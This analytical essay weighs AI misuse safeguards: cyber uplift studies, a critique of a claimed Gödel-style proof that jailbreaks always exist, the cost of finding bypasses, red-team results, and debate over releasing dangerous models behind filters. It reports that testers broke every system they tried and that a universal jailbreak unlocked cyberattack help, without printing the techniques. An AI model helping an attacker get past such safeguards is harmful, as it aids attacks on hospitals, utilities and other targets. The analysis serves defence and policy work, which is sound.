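People who get help with hacking face fewer physical obstacles to using it. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight cybersecurity tasks. Those who had code from an AI model got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet, with an uncertainty range of 0.16 to 1.71 steps.

RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a study in which AI helped novices most with the first questions in an attack chain. The researchers suggest that this early help gave people basic skills and the motivation to continue. If so, an assistant could increase the number of serious attempts, which Clymer and colleagues treat as fixed. Half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-up messages. Refusals therefore slowed them down, though a few extra messages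 would hardly put off a determined attacker.

### Does a bypass always exist?

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. This judgement comes from experience, much like the common view that all large programs contain bugs. Anthropic expects many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones, and wants to find the major ones before malicious people do.

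In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, NIST researcher Vassilev (2025) offers a mathematical proof that, for any set of safety rules, some prompts will get past them. He bases it on Gödel's theorem that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth.

The proof imagines an AI system that accepts prompts of any length, and a policy that blocks infinitely many of them. For a blocked prompt x and a number n, it considers the statement

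"every program that outputs x is longer than n bits."

There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so they can output only finitely many prompts. The statement must therefore be true for infinitely many blocked prompts. A program could search through all possible proofs until it found a proof of this statement for some x, then output that x. It would need a fixed number of bits for its instructions, plus about log₂ n bits to store n. If the instructions take 1,000 bits and n is a million, the whole program takes about 1,020 bits. If it found a proof, it would output x using far fewer than a million bits, which contradicts the statement it had proved. So no such proof can exist, even though the statement is true for some prompts.

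This argument soundly shows that some truths about program length can't be proved. But a filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and by definition the policy already blocks every prompt that the proof considers. The theorem also applies to a filter that blocks everything, even though no jailbreak can get through such a filter.

Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, whose prompts have a maximum length. In one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false, and the proof counts the checker's failure to prove it as success, so this version doesn't establish that a working jailbreak exists either.

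The paper's informal argument is more convincing. Language is ambiguous, and people can express a harmful request in a huge number of ways. A useful system also has to answer many dual-use questions, which attackers and defenders may ask in identical words. These are good reasons to expect some failures in any useful system, but they aren't enough to estimate how many there are or how hard they are to find.

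Even a correct proof that a bypass exists wouldn't show that anyone can afford to find it. Suppose each attempt costs one cent and an attacker tries prompts at random. If one prompt in 100,000 works, finding it costs about $1,000 on average. If one in a trillion works, it costs about $10 billion. Real attackers pay much less because they learn from their failures. Vassilev acknowledges that his proof doesn't show attackers how to find a bypass and that new rules can make the search harder.

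Davies and his team at UK AISI broke every system they tested, but some took them hours instead of minutes. That delay can stop a novice who would give up after an afternoon, but it matters much less if an expert publishes the jailbreak and the developer is slow to fix it.

FAR.AI is more optimistic about what developers can do now. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that every weakness its testers found belongs to a known class of attack with an existing defence, and concludes: "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." The large differences between developers on its leaderboard support that conclusion for the models that did badly.

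These results don't show that the best developers could close the remaining gaps by choosing to. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of FAR.AI's prepared attacks, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who is FAR.AI's chief executive, report that someone has since found a universal jailbreak that made it help with cyberattacks. Anthropic and FAR.AI can both be right, because weak safeguards are largely a developer's choice even though strong ones still sometimes fail.

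### Releasing a dangerous model behind a filter

Some critics doubt that developers should rely on filters to release a model with dangerous abilities. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls Fable 5 the "supposed safe version" of Mythos and notes that people bypassed its restriction within days. The known bypasses only weakly support this doubt, since they don't seem to have unlocked the abilities that make Mythos dangerous. But a thousand hours of testing before release also offers limited reassurance, because the public can spend far longer on a popular model in its first day.

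Moussouris objects for nearly the opposite reason. Like Campbell and colleagues, she thinks restrictions mainly burden defenders, and in a later article for Luta Security she even calls models that limit themselves more dangerous than models without guardrails. But if only one model has a dangerous ability, a filter can give defenders time to find and fix flaws first. That time may be short, since Moussouris expected many other models to match Fable and Mythos within months.

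I think the case for releasing a dangerous model behind filters is strongest when the harm takes months of work and many correct answers, because the developer has time to notice a jailbreak and repair it or withdraw the model. When a cyberattack takes only hours, an attacker with a single working jailbreak may cause the damage before anyone reports it, so protection depends on the filter alone. Restricting such abilities to vetted users is safer until developers can show that they detect and stop misuse that quickly.

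Protection can also come from outside the AI system. In Clymer and colleagues' formula, safeguards lower an attack's chance of success, while better-defended infrastructure can lower both that chance and the damage if the attack succeeds. If hospitals and power companies repair a flaw before attackers use it, the attackers gain nothing from a jailbroken model that finds the flaw, regardless of which company's filter failed.
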